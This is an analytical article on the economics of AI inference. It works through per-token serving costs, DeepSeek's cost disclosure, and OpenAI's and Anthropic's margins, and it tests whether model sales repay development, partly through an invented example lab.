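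Large batches slow the output each user receives. In that test, speed fell from 74 tokens a second to 15, which is still faster than most people read but would hold up an agent writing thousands of lines of code. Labs can sell faster answers, but they cost more to produce. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* puts the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro between $1.41 and $5.92 per million tokens, depending on the chip, when each user receives 200 tokens a second.

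Reading a prompt costs less per token than writing an answer. The model can process all the tokens in a prompt at once, which keeps the chips busy calculating. But it has to write the answer one token after another, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Many operators use separate groups of chips for the two jobs, so that a long prompt from one user doesn't interrupt another user's answer.

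Caching makes repeated prompts cheaper still, because the lab can save the results of processing text and reuse them. A coding agent typically resends the whole conversation with each request, including the files it has already read. In a SemiAnalysis test that replays real coding sessions, most of each request comes from the cache. DeepSeek V4 Pro costs about 1 cent per million tokens in this test, running on the GB300 at 70 tokens a second for each user. That is a small fraction of the cost in the table at a similar speed, which shows why an agent can use an enormous number of tokens at a fairly low cost. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the test uses newer software and, for machines that split reading from writing, SemiAnalysis now divides by only one of the two groups of chips.

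Model size affects cost through both calculation and memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights, but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. Those 49 billion active parameters largely determine how much calculation a token needs, but all 1.6 trillion have to fit in memory, where they take up about 800 gigabytes. A GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and a GB200 chip has 192, and the extra space lets the newer GB300 rack handle larger batches. As a result, at 27 tokens a second for each user, a token cost 2.3 times as much on the GB200 as on the GB300, even though a GB300 chip costs 20% more per hour.

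Long conversations use up memory as well, because the chips keep working data for every token in them. Suppose a rack has 10 terabytes of free memory and the model needs 100 kilobytes per token. The rack can hold 12,500 conversations of 8,000 tokens, but only 200 conversations of 500,000 tokens. With fewer users in the batch, each bears a larger share of the rack's cost.

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which mainly increases the number of tokens rather than the cost of each one. If a model writes 9,500 tokens of working and a 500-token answer, the lab produces 20 times as many tokens as the answer contains.

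Finally, a lab needs enough machines for its busiest hour, so some sit idle at other times unless it finds them other work. DeepSeek says it runs its models on all its machines during the day and moves some to research and training at night (reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*). A lab that does this can charge those night hours to development, which lowers its serving cost but not its total bill.

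### DeepSeek's disclosure

DeepSeek is one of the few developers to have published both its token counts and its machine use. It reported using an average of about 227 machines, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, to serve its V3 and R1 models over 24 hours at the end of February 2025. Assuming that each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, it calculated a daily cost of $87,072. Its revenue would have been $562,027 if it had charged R1 prices for every token.

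Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists those prices, and multiplying them by DeepSeek's token counts reproduces the total, apart from rounding:

| | Tokens, billion | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens from the cache | 342 | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| Other prompt tokens | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Answer tokens | 168 | $2.19 | $367,900 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,100 |

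Dividing the daily cost by 776 billion tokens gives 11 cents per million. DeepSeek also reported that each machine processed about 73,700 prompt tokens a second, including cached ones, or generated about 14,800 answer tokens a second. At $16 an hour for a machine's eight chips, the formula gives 6 cents per million prompt tokens and 30 cents per million answer tokens. Applying those rates to the day's prompt and answer tokens gives a total of about $87,100, so DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another.

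Headlines about the disclosure gave a profit margin of 545%, which is profit as a percentage of cost. As a share of revenue, the profit is 85%.

DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower, and Analytics Vidhya lists three reasons. DeepSeek charged less for V3 than for R1, it charged less at night, and people used its website and app for free. The cost includes the computing for free users, while the theoretical revenue counts their use as if they had paid full price. DeepSeek would have covered the $87,072 by collecting about 15% of the theoretical revenue, but it didn't publish its actual revenue, so we can't tell from the disclosure whether it did.

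The cost is also favourable to DeepSeek because it leaves out the hours that machines spent on other work at night. If DeepSeek had paid for its peak of 278 machines all day and had no other use for them, the cost would have been about $106,800, or 23% more.

DeepSeek's disclosure is good evidence that a skilled operator could serve a strong model for about 11 cents per million tokens on early-2025 hardware. It is much weaker evidence about Claude or ChatGPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the number of active parameters in their main models. R1 used 37 billion. If a closed model used ten times as many, its tokens might cost ten times as much to serve on the same chips.

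### What independent hosts charge

Companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to models that other companies have released for download. They have no frontier model of their own to promote, and a host that keeps selling below cost will eventually run out of money. Their prices are therefore a rough upper limit on what an efficient operator spends to serve a given model.

An outsider has to average the prompt and answer prices, weighted by a realistic mix of tokens. Suppose a host charges $0.30 per million prompt tokens and $1.20 per million answer tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With eight prompt tokens for each answer token, its average price is $0.40 per million tokens. At 26 tokens a second for each user, a host that owns its GB300 chips would need 27% utilisation to cover the cost of its machines at that price. A host that rents them at the reserved price would need 51%. Both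 utilisation rates are plausible, so the price could last. If the average price were $0.10, the host would lose money even with its machines always full, unless it served users more slowly or had better software.

One host's price is weak evidence of what a token costs to serve, because hosts also have investors and may sell below cost to win customers. Similar prices from several hosts over several months are better evidence. The hosts should also be running the same version of the model, since a host can cut its costs by storing the weights less precisely.

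Market average prices are harder to use for estimating serving costs. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, which weights prices by how much customers use each model, put the average at $0.65 per million tokens on November 21, 2026, down from $0.79 a week earlier. The cost of serving is unlikely to have fallen by 18% in a week. The index falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no price changes, and it mixes open models with closed ones.

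For a closed model, the difficulty is again its unknown size. Models of similar ability can differ greatly in cost, so an outsider can't reliably estimate a closed model's cost from hosts' prices for a comparable open model. The investor Tunguz points out that GLM-5.3-Flash, with 18 billion active parameters, matches Claude Opus 4.8 on a widely used index of model ability, at a cost 90% to 97% lower. The hosts' prices for GLM show what that level of ability can cost, but Anthropic may be spending far more to provide it.

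### Revenue and cost per megawatt

The electrical capacity of a lab's data centres is sometimes easier to find than its token counts. The costs of chips, buildings and electricity all rise roughly in proportion to that capacity, so an outsider can compare yearly revenue per megawatt with yearly cost per megawatt.

Tunguz quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who said in August 2026 that computing costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. Patel was describing capacity used for serving, so if both figures are annual, the serving margin at $50 million per megawatt is 70% to 80%.

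The cost figure agrees with other evidence. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs GB200 NVL72* (2026) gives the B200's speed per chip and per megawatt, which works out at about 585 chips per megawatt. At an ownership cost of $1.73 per chip-hour, a megawatt costs $8.9 million a year. A lab renting from the owner would pay more, and Patel's range equals $2 to $3 per chip-hour.

OpenAI's spending also fits. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025 and that it spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing. If its capacity averaged 1.25 gigawatts, the midpoint, it paid about $13 million per megawatt.

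Revenue per megawatt depends much more on which megawatts are included. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $10.5 million per megawatt, less than the cost of the capacity. But much of that capacity was for research and training, so the shortfall doesn't show that OpenAI served its users at a loss.

Anthropic's third-quarter results provide a similar test of Patel's figure of $50 million per megawatt. At $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, its annualized compute bill would pay for roughly 2,600 to 3,900 megawatts. Its annualized revenue was therefore $17 million to $26 million per megawatt. To earn $50 million on each megawatt used for serving, Anthropic would have had to devote between a third and a half of its capacity to serving. That is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't publish the split. It also paid unusually high prices for some of its computing that quarter, so its actual capacity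 was probably smaller than estimated here.

Those prices can change the margin substantially. Silicon Data put the rental price of a B200 at $6.94 an hour in November 2026. At that price, a megawatt costs about $36 million a year, and $50 million of revenue would leave a margin of 29% instead of 70% or more.

Capacity figures are uncertain too. Epoch AI notes that a site's total power can be 1.1 to 1.7 times the power of its computing equipment, and it isn't always clear which of the two a reported figure measures. Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic at the end of 2025 comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors.

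Unlike the other two checks, this one doesn't require knowing the model's size. But it can't give the cost of a token unless the lab also reveals how many tokens it processes. High revenue per megawatt may come from an efficient model or from high prices.

### Cost per token and cost per task

Newer chips have made it much cheaper to serve the same model. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* compares two generations of Nvidia chips. At 54 tokens a second for each user, R1 costs $0.59 per million tokens on the H100 and $0.082 on the GB200, or 86% less. The GB200 costs 59% more per hour but processes about eleven times as many tokens. At 100 tokens a second the gap is wider, with R1 costing $2.18 per million tokens on the H100 and $0.11 on the GB200.

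Nvidia claims larger savings. Bacudo (2026), in *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs*, reported that the company advertised up to 35 times lower cost per token for its newest racks than for the H100's generation. That is a best case for fast answers, and the saving at ordinary speeds is smaller.

Better software also lowers costs on chips a lab already has. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* shows that the cost of running V4.1 Flash, a smaller DeepSeek model, on the B300 is 56% below its result from October 2, 2026. SemiAnalysis also found that engineers at AMD, Nvidia's rival, made V4 run more than 100 times faster on AMD chips within 26 days of the model's release. The software barely worked at first, so a lab that already serves a model well is unlikely to see gains that large.

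Rising rents have offset part of this. The hourly price of an H100 fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to about $2.80 at the end of 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. But the Chinese business site TMTPost reported in *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* that B200 rents rose between May and November 2026, by 28% for immediate use, 22% on one-year contracts and 14% on two-year contracts. If rent rises by 28% while software cuts the cost per token by 56%, the cost per token falls by 44% overall.

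Demand seems to be growing faster than the supply of chips, even with these gains. On Nvidia's November 2026 earnings call, its finance chief said customers were renewing leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price. Prices per token were falling at the same time, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026).

Part of the demand comes from people giving models longer jobs. Labs rarely publish the number of tokens used per task, so there is less evidence on it than on cost. The closest available figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. According to Converge Digest, OpenRouter's data show that coding agents and interactive assistants rose from 11% of programming queries to roughly half in a year. These tools use far more tokens than a single question does, but the figure doesn't measure how many tokens each job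 takes.

The cost of a task is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the cost per token, so it falls only if the cost per token shrinks by a larger factor than the number of tokens grows. Moving R1 from the H100 to the GB200 cuts the cost per token to about a seventh. A job of 200,000 tokens would then cost 1.6 cents instead of 11.8. If the job grew tenfold, to 2 million tokens, it would cost 16.4 cents, or 39% more than the original job cost on the H100.

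The increase is much larger when an agent replaces a simple question. A 2,000-token exchange on the H100 costs about a tenth of a cent, so the 2-million-token job on the newer chip costs nearly 140 times as much. If 90% of the agent's tokens came from a cache at a tenth of the usual cost, the job would cost about 3 cents, still 26 times as much as the question.

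## Testing whether prices cover the cost of serving all users

A lab that profits on every token it sells at full price may still not cover the cost of serving all its users, including those who pay nothing and subscribers who use far more than their fee would buy at metered prices.

### How a high margin on tokens shrinks

Larkfield, the invented lab, has a list price of $16 per million tokens but earns an average of $10. Serving any user costs it $4 per million. The table splits Larkfield's year by type of customer. The last column gives the share of revenue left after counting that row and every row above it.

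| | Tokens, trillion | Revenue, $ billion | Serving, $ billion | Other costs, $ billion | Margin so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered, at list price | 225 | 3.6 | 0.9 | none | 75% |
| Metered, at a 25% discount | 200 | 2.4 | 0.8 | none | 72% |
| Metered, through marketplaces | 125 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 68% |
| Subscriptions | 450 | 2.0 | 1.8 | none | 56% |
| Free users | 500 | 0 | 2.0 | none | 36% |
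| Payment processing and support | none | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 30% |

After serving costs, Larkfield keeps 75% of what its full-price customers pay, but only 30% of its total revenue. Discounts explain little of the gap, because a customer who pays a quarter less still leaves a margin of 67%. Subscribers lower the overall margin more, because they use 45% of the tokens Larkfield sells but bring in only 20% of its revenue. Larkfield still keeps about 10% of their fees as profit, far less than it keeps on metered sales. Serving free users lowers the overall margin by another 20 percentage points.

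The margin can also fall without any change in prices or serving costs. If all of Larkfield's full-price customers started buying through a marketplace that keeps a fifth of the price, Larkfield would pay another $0.72 billion in fees and its gross margin would drop to 23%.

### OpenAI's two gross margins

In early 2026 about 910 million people used ChatGPT each week, and about 55 million paid for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which summarises a report on OpenAI's internal documents, says the company's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, short of its 46% target. OpenAI's cost of running models quadrupled in 2025, partly because demand exceeded its forecasts and it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. It now expects margins of 52% to 67% in later years, though it had earlier hoped to reach 70% by 2029.

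The audited accounts that Zitron published give different margins.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted gross margin | 40% | 33% |
| Cost of revenue implied by that margin | $2.2 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Audited cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Gross margin calculated from the audited accounts | 28% | 43% |

The adjusted margin fell by 7 points in 2025, while the audited one rose by 14. A likely reason is that OpenAI counts all free users in the adjusted figure but books part of the cost of serving them outside cost of revenue. Sales and marketing would be the natural place, since a free service helps find subscribers, and OpenAI's costs in that category rose from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion in 2025. If about $1.3 billion of that was computing for free users, the two margins for 2025 would agree.

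This is an inference, because the leaked extracts don't break down sales and marketing. It also can't be the whole explanation. In 2024 the audited cost was higher than the adjusted one, so OpenAI must leave some costs out of its adjusted figure. Companies often exclude share-based pay. If OpenAI left out similar costs in 2025, it would have recorded more than $1.3 billion of spending on free users outside cost of revenue.

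An outsider can still test the worst case, in which all $5.73 billion of OpenAI's sales and marketing expense went on serving free users. Adding that to the audited cost of revenue gives $13.23 billion, about 1% more than OpenAI's revenue. Some of the sales and marketing expense must have paid for advertising and sales staff, so revenue very probably covered the cost of serving everyone in 2025. This could be wrong mainly if OpenAI booked some serving costs as research and development.

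*An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for the investment-research firm PitchBook, estimates that free users cost OpenAI about $2.9 billion to serve, and treats this cost as already included in the 33% margin. If the estimate covers 2025, the cost equals 22% of that year's revenue, and OpenAI's margin without free users would have been about 55%. The estimate is rough. Rolfes applies it to 910 million nonpaying users, but The Decoder gives that figure for all weekly users. Subtracting the 55 million subscribers leaves about 855 million free users, who would each cost OpenAI about $3.40 a year.

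Advertising could pay for most of the cost Rolfes estimates if OpenAI meets its forecast of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026. OpenAI launched advertisements in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, and within about six weeks they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, or 3% of the estimate.

Rolfes also estimates that a paying user costs $78 to $89 a month to serve, and concludes that only the $200 Pro plan and custom business contracts cover their costs. But Rolfes derived this estimate from OpenAI's total spending in the first quarter of 2026, which included research, training and sales as well as serving, and came to $2.22 for each dollar of revenue. At a gross margin of 33%, cost of revenue would account for only 67 cents of the $2.22, or about $23 a month for each subscriber, compared with about $35 of revenue. Even these figures are crude, because they divide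 all of OpenAI's revenue, including what developers pay for metered use, among its subscribers.

Rolfes makes the same mistake in suggesting that OpenAI could become profitable by cutting the cost of each query by 60% to 75%. Even if serving had cost nothing, OpenAI would still have spent $1.55 for every dollar it earned.

### What Anthropic's 85% measures

Anthropic's gross margin has improved much more than OpenAI's. Tunguz puts it at −94% for 2024, when Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue, and press reports projected about 40% for 2025. After Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, a much higher figure of 85% began to circulate. In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo treated it as an answer to people who doubted the business.

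The 85% is an analysts' figure, not a line in Anthropic's accounts. 许's article *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, attributes it to SemiAnalysis, whose analysts discussed the prospectus on October 27. One of them, Joey Brookhart, put the gross margin on inference at 85%, a "compute margin" at 41% and the incremental gross margin at 90%. An incremental margin is the share of each extra dollar of revenue left after the extra cost of earning it. 许 warns against treating these measures as interchangeable or as the company's overall profit margin.

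The prospectus supports a figure of about this size. Anthropic's income statement has a single line for compute, but *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing also splits the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Most of it went on research and development, and less than a third, by estimate, on serving customers. A third would be about $3.0 billion, and revenue for the half-year was $16.3 billion, so the serving margin was above 81%. An 85% margin would mean that serving cost $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill.

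Power figures also suggest that prices cover the cost of serving users. The SemiAnalysis analysts said that Anthropic's revenue per megawatt used for inference had risen from about $16 million in 2025 to more than $60 million. Dylan Patel put the cost at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, which leaves a margin of 6% to 38% on revenue of $16 million and 75% to 83% on $60 million. This check isn't independent, though, because both the revenue and cost figures come from SemiAnalysis.

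DeLong (2026) reconstructs the firm's earlier reasoning in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*. In July 2026, the firm thought Anthropic's inference margin had risen from about 38% to over 70% within a year. It attributed the increase to cheaper tokens, agents' heavy use of cached text, and customers' move from the mid-priced Sonnet models to the more expensive Opus and Fable.

A serving margin leaves out several costs that a gross margin would normally include:

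- **Fees to cloud companies.** Marketplaces brought in $7.8 billion of Anthropic's first-half revenue. If they kept a fifth of it, which is only an assumption, their fees would take almost 10 points off the margin, reducing 85% to about 75%.
- **Payment processing and customer support.** Anthropic doesn't disclose these separately.
- **Possibly free users.** Downing describes the serving share as computing for customers, which may or may not include people who pay nothing. If it doesn't, every $1 billion spent on free users over the half-year would take off another 6 points.

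The figure also predates the third quarter, when Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for short-term compute. If Anthropic split all its compute between serving and development in the same proportions as in the first half, the serving margin stayed at about 84%. If all the short-term compute went to serving and the rest was split in those proportions, the margin fell to about 63%.

SemiAnalysis's 41% compute margin is harder to interpret. "Compute margin" most obviously means the share of revenue left after paying for all computing, including development. By that definition, Anthropic's margin was 45% in the first half of 2026, 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third. None of these is exactly 41%, so SemiAnalysis may have used its own estimates or also subtracted something else.

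In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue covered the cost of serving all its users, including free ones, and an outsider can work this out without any of these estimates. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute of every kind, including research and training. Even if all of that had gone to serving users, it would have had 42 cents left, or about 32 cents if marketplaces kept a fifth of their sales. The same test is inconclusive for late 2025, when Anthropic spent about $1.50 on compute for each dollar of revenue.

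Outside estimates made before the filing were much less favourable. PitchBook (2026) used computing data to estimate Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. The filed accounts show that 52% of that quarter's revenue was left after paying for all compute, including training. For 44% to be right, fees, support and other items would have to cost more than all development compute, which is very unlikely.

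### A heavy user on a flat-rate plan

To argue that labs subsidise their heaviest subscribers, people often work out what the same use would cost at metered prices. Take a programmer on the $200 Claude Max plan whose coding agent processes a billion tokens in a month with Opus 5.5. Nearly all of those tokens are text that the agent resends with each request. Suppose the metered price for cached text is a tenth of the normal input price.

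| | Tokens, million | Price per million | Metered price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 950 | $0.40 | $380 |
| New input | 40 | $4 | $160 |
| Output | 10 | $20 | $200 |
| Total | 1,000 | | $740 |

The programmer pays $200 for use that would cost $740 at metered prices, an apparent subsidy of $540. Someone who forgot the discount for cached text would calculate a metered price of $4,160, almost 21 times the fee.

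The lab's cost depends on its serving margin on metered tokens. At a margin of 85%, the lab spends $111 on this use and makes $89 on the subscriber. At 70%, it spends $222 and loses $22. At 40%, roughly Anthropic's projected margin for 2025, it loses $244. The lab breaks even at 73%. The same subscriber could therefore have been unprofitable in 2025 and profitable in 2026, even if the fee and the amount of use stayed the same.

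Valuing a subscriber's usage at the metered price overstates the subsidy, mainly because that price includes the lab's profit on metered sales. It also counts tokens that the subscriber would never have bought at metered rates. Someone who lets an agent run all night on a flat fee might stop it after an hour if they were charged for each token.

The exception is when a lab has more demand than capacity. Serving a subscriber then means selling fewer tokens to metered customers, and the lost sales are a real cost. The metered price is closer to the right measure in this case, provided that the lab would have sold the tokens. If the lab instead rents extra capacity at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, the subscriber's use costs more than the average.

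A plan can also make money overall while losing it on the heaviest users. Suppose 100 people pay $200 each. Eighty use a tenth as much as the programmer, 15 use the same amount as the programmer, and five use five times as much.

| | Light users | Heavy users | Extreme users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Fees | $16,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Metered price of their use | $5,920 | $11,100 | $18,500 | $35,520 |
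| Cost at an 85% margin | $888 | $1,665 | $2,775 | $5,328 |

The lab keeps almost three quarters of the fees, even though each extreme user costs it $355 more than the fee. Valued at metered prices, the use exceeds the fees by more than $15,000 a month, but serving it costs the lab much less than those prices. If the lab's margin on metered tokens were 40%, the same use would cost it $21,312 and the plan would lose money.

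Labs don't publish how use varies among their subscribers, so this distribution is invented. Anthropic's totals are better evidence. According to Sacra, subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 21% of revenue. If the share was the same in the first half of the year, subscribers paid about $3.4 billion. That exceeds the $3.0 billion upper limit on Anthropic's entire serving cost, based on Downing's account of the filing. Subscription fees would therefore have covered that cost even if subscribers had used all the capacity and metered customers none. The plans as a group probably cover their serving cost, though some subscribers surely cost more than they pay.

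### Usage limits and metered billing

A lab that loses money on its heaviest subscribers can raise the fee, limit use or charge for use above a limit. A higher fee would also drive away light users, who are the most profitable, while a limit affects only the heaviest users. If the lab in the example capped its five extreme users at a billion tokens each, its serving cost would fall from $5,328 to $3,108. It would be better off even if all five cancelled.

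Anthropic has used limits and metered charges together. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, written after the company filed its confidential prospectus in June 2026, notes that Anthropic had recently added usage limits that frustrated many customers. Subscribers can now pay for use beyond their plan's allowance. Large organisations on the self-service Enterprise plan pay $20 a month per employee, with a minimum of 20 employees, plus metered rates for everything those employees use. Sacra also lists a charge of 8 cents an hour for running agents on Anthropic's own systems, on top of token charges.

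Metered billing shifts the risk of heavy use from the lab to the customer. Forrester reports that some organisations have already cut back on Claude Code because of its cost, so a lab that moves heavy users onto metered billing should expect their use to fall. If the lost use cost more than it brought in, the lab is better off, but its token counts and growth will look worse.

Forrester described AI use as still partly subsidised and predicted that investors wouldn't accept this once Anthropic was a public company, but it gave no figure for the subsidy. Anthropic later published accounts for the second quarter of 2026 showing that its revenue covered all its compute costs. Any subsidy for serving users that quarter therefore came from other customers, not investors.

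### Price cuts and how much room they leave

Low prices don't necessarily mean low margins, because a cheap model may also be cheap to serve. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai are examples. Epoch AI's breakdown of their accounts puts MiniMax's serving cost at about $38 million on revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, a serving margin of roughly 29%. Z.ai's serving cost was about $9 million on revenue of $27 million in the first half of 2025, a margin of roughly 65%. Epoch AI rounds its percentages, so the true margins could be several points higher or lower. Gross margins would be lower because they also subtract other costs.

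Both labs therefore earned more than they spent on serving, and their large losses came from other costs. But both labs were tiny compared with Anthropic, and the figures are from 2025, before the 2026 price cuts.

PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving, and that private lenders are funding the difference. This may be true of some sellers, but serving costs vary widely with chips and speed. A very low price is therefore evidence of a subsidy only if the seller couldn't serve the model that cheaply at the speed it offers.

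OpenAI is putting more direct pressure on Anthropic. Sacra describes OpenAI's cuts to metered prices as aggressive. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter in the week ending August 18, 2026, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. SemiAnalysis said that OpenAI had also been offering discounts to Anthropic's customers to win business contracts. Open models add to the pressure, as American hosts sell access to Kimi K3, a large open Chinese model, to businesses that don't want to send their data to China.

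The effect of a price cut depends on the margin a lab starts with. The table holds serving costs constant. It uses SemiAnalysis's 85% margin for Anthropic and, for OpenAI in 2025, both the 55% margin calculated without free users and the reported 33%.

| Starting margin | After a 10% price cut | After a 30% price cut | After a 50% price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83% | 79% | 70% |
| 55% | 50% | 36% | 10% |
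| 33% | 26% | 4% | −34% |

A lab with a high margin can cut its prices a long way before it sells below cost, but it still has to sell more tokens to earn the same profit. After a 30% price cut, a lab that started with an 85% margin needs to sell 55% more tokens, while one that started with a 55% margin needs to sell 120% more. If the table is roughly right, OpenAI was in a poor position to start a price war on its 2025 costs, although its costs may have fallen since.

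The cuts have cost Anthropic relatively little so far. The $600 million reduction that Nolan reports between the second and third quarters of 2026 is about 3% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. At a serving margin of about 85%, losing that revenue lowers the margin by less than a percentage point.

The reduction matters more for the operating result, because it was slightly larger than the quarter's operating loss of $567 million. With the extra revenue and the same costs, Anthropic would have roughly broken even, and its adjusted margin would have been about 3 points higher. This assumes customers would have used just as much at the old prices. Some would probably have used less, so the cuts probably cost Anthropic less than $600 million overall.

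The reduction could grow quickly. Models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to Lorica. When customers move to new models this fast, a lower price on a new model soon applies to most of what Anthropic sells. Large customers can also bargain for lower prices. The five biggest accounted for about 21% of third-quarter revenue, or $3.6 billion, so an extra 10% discount for them would reduce revenue by about $360 million a quarter.

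As DeLong reconstructs the argument, SemiAnalysis expected Anthropic to keep its pricing power because open models were still noticeably worse at demanding office work and computing capacity would stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. While customers want more tokens than the labs can supply, a lab can charge for the value of the work instead of competing on cost. DeLong doubts this will last and asks whether businesses will settle on smaller AI budgets once their first enthusiasm has passed.

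DeLong also asks whether cloud companies and chipmakers will raise their own prices to take a larger share of the profit. If a lab has a serving margin of 85%, a doubling of its computing costs would reduce that margin to 70%, the same as halving its prices would. OpenAI's reported 2025 margin was 33%, so an increase of about 50% in its cost of revenue would eliminate the margin.

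## Charging the cost of developing models

Larkfield, the invented lab, has $3 billion left after its cost of revenue and spends $6 billion on development compute. Whether its sales repay development depends on which model's development you count. Last year, when the lab was smaller, it developed the model it sells now. This year's $6 billion pays for a model that is not yet on sale.

### Counting by year and counting by model

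A lab's profit can be calculated by year or by model. The yearly figure is everything the lab earns in a year minus everything it spends that year, so the cost of developing next year's model counts against this year's revenue. To calculate profit by model, you take what a model earns over its lifetime and subtract the cost of developing and serving it.

Suppose Larkfield's current model cost $2 billion to develop and will be on sale for exactly this year.

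| $ billion | By year | By model |
|---|---|---|
| Left after cost of revenue | 3 | 3 |
| Development compute | 6 (next model) | 2 (model on sale) |
| Result | −3 | +1 |

Neither column includes the $3 billion Larkfield spends on staff, marketing and overheads. The model on sale would lose money too if Larkfield charged even half of that to it.

Company accounts follow the yearly method, because accounting rules generally require a company to record research as a cost when it does the work. The yearly result is the better guide to how much money backers have to supply. The result for each model is more useful for judging whether earlier spending was worthwhile, but labs don't publish it, so outsiders have to estimate it.

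### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for years that counting profit by year makes labs look worse than they are. "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year," The Decoder quotes him as saying. In an August 2025 interview with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, he gave an example in which each model costs ten times as much as the one before and earns twice its training cost in the following year.

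| Year | Sales of last year's model, $ billion | Training the next model, $ billion | Company's result, $ billion | Profit on the model trained that year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | +1 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 | not yet known |

The company's yearly loss grows from $0.1 billion to $8 billion, even though both models it has sold make a profit. Amodei compared this to founding a new, much more expensive company each year while the previous one pays off.

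He called the example a cartoon, and it leaves out the cost of serving the model. Sales of twice the training cost cover that cost only if the serving margin is at least 50%. Anthropic projected a gross margin of about 40% for 2025, the year he gave the interview. At that margin, the $2 billion of sales would leave $0.8 billion, less than the $1 billion spent on training.

Amodei gave a version that includes the cost of serving in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve, and it earns $4 billion, so it makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. The company loses $7 billion that year because it also spends $10 billion on the next model.

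The arithmetic is sound, but the last entry in the table matters most. Each model costs ten times as much as the one before, so the loss on one failed model would exceed the profits from all the earlier ones. By the end of 2025 the lab has spent $11.1 billion on training and taken in $2.2 billion. If the third model earns only as much as the second, the lab will have lost $6.9 billion over three generations, even though the first two models were profitable.

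Amodei acknowledged this risk to Collison. He said that if models stopped improving, a lab would take a one-time loss on its latest training and return to its earlier size. When Collison suggested that models pay back their cost in nine to twelve months, Amodei declined to give a figure and said only that the business looks very viable model by model.

### Where the argument fails

The argument depends on three quantities: the serving margin (*m*), the revenue a model earns over its life for each dollar spent developing it (*V*), and the next model's cost as a multiple of the current one's (*g*).

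- A model repays its own development if *m* × *V* is more than 1.
- The lab can also pay for the next model out of sales if *m* × *V* is more than *g*.

In the February example, *m* is 75% and *V* is 4, so *m* × *V* is 3, and *g* is 10. Every model can be profitable while the company loses money when *m* × *V* is between 1 and *g*.

The next table varies that example. The model always costs $1 billion and sells at the same monthly rate, about $333 million.

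| Months on sale | Serving margin | Next model, $ billion | Left after serving, $ billion | Profit on the model, $ billion | Left after paying for the next model, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 75% | 10 | 3.00 | +2.00 | −7.00 |
| 12 | 75% | 3 | 3.00 | +2.00 | 0 |
| 12 | 75% | 2 | 3.00 | +2.00 | +1.00 |
| 6 | 75% | 10 | 1.50 | +0.50 | −8.50 |
| 3 | 75% | 10 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −9.25 |
| 12 | 33% | 10 | 1.32 | +0.32 | −8.68 |
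| 6 | 33% | 10 | 0.66 | −0.34 | −9.34 |

At a 75% margin, the model earns back its development cost in four months, so it can be profitable even if it is replaced fairly soon. At 33%, OpenAI's reported margin for 2025, that takes nine months, and the model would be unprofitable if a rival released a better one after six.

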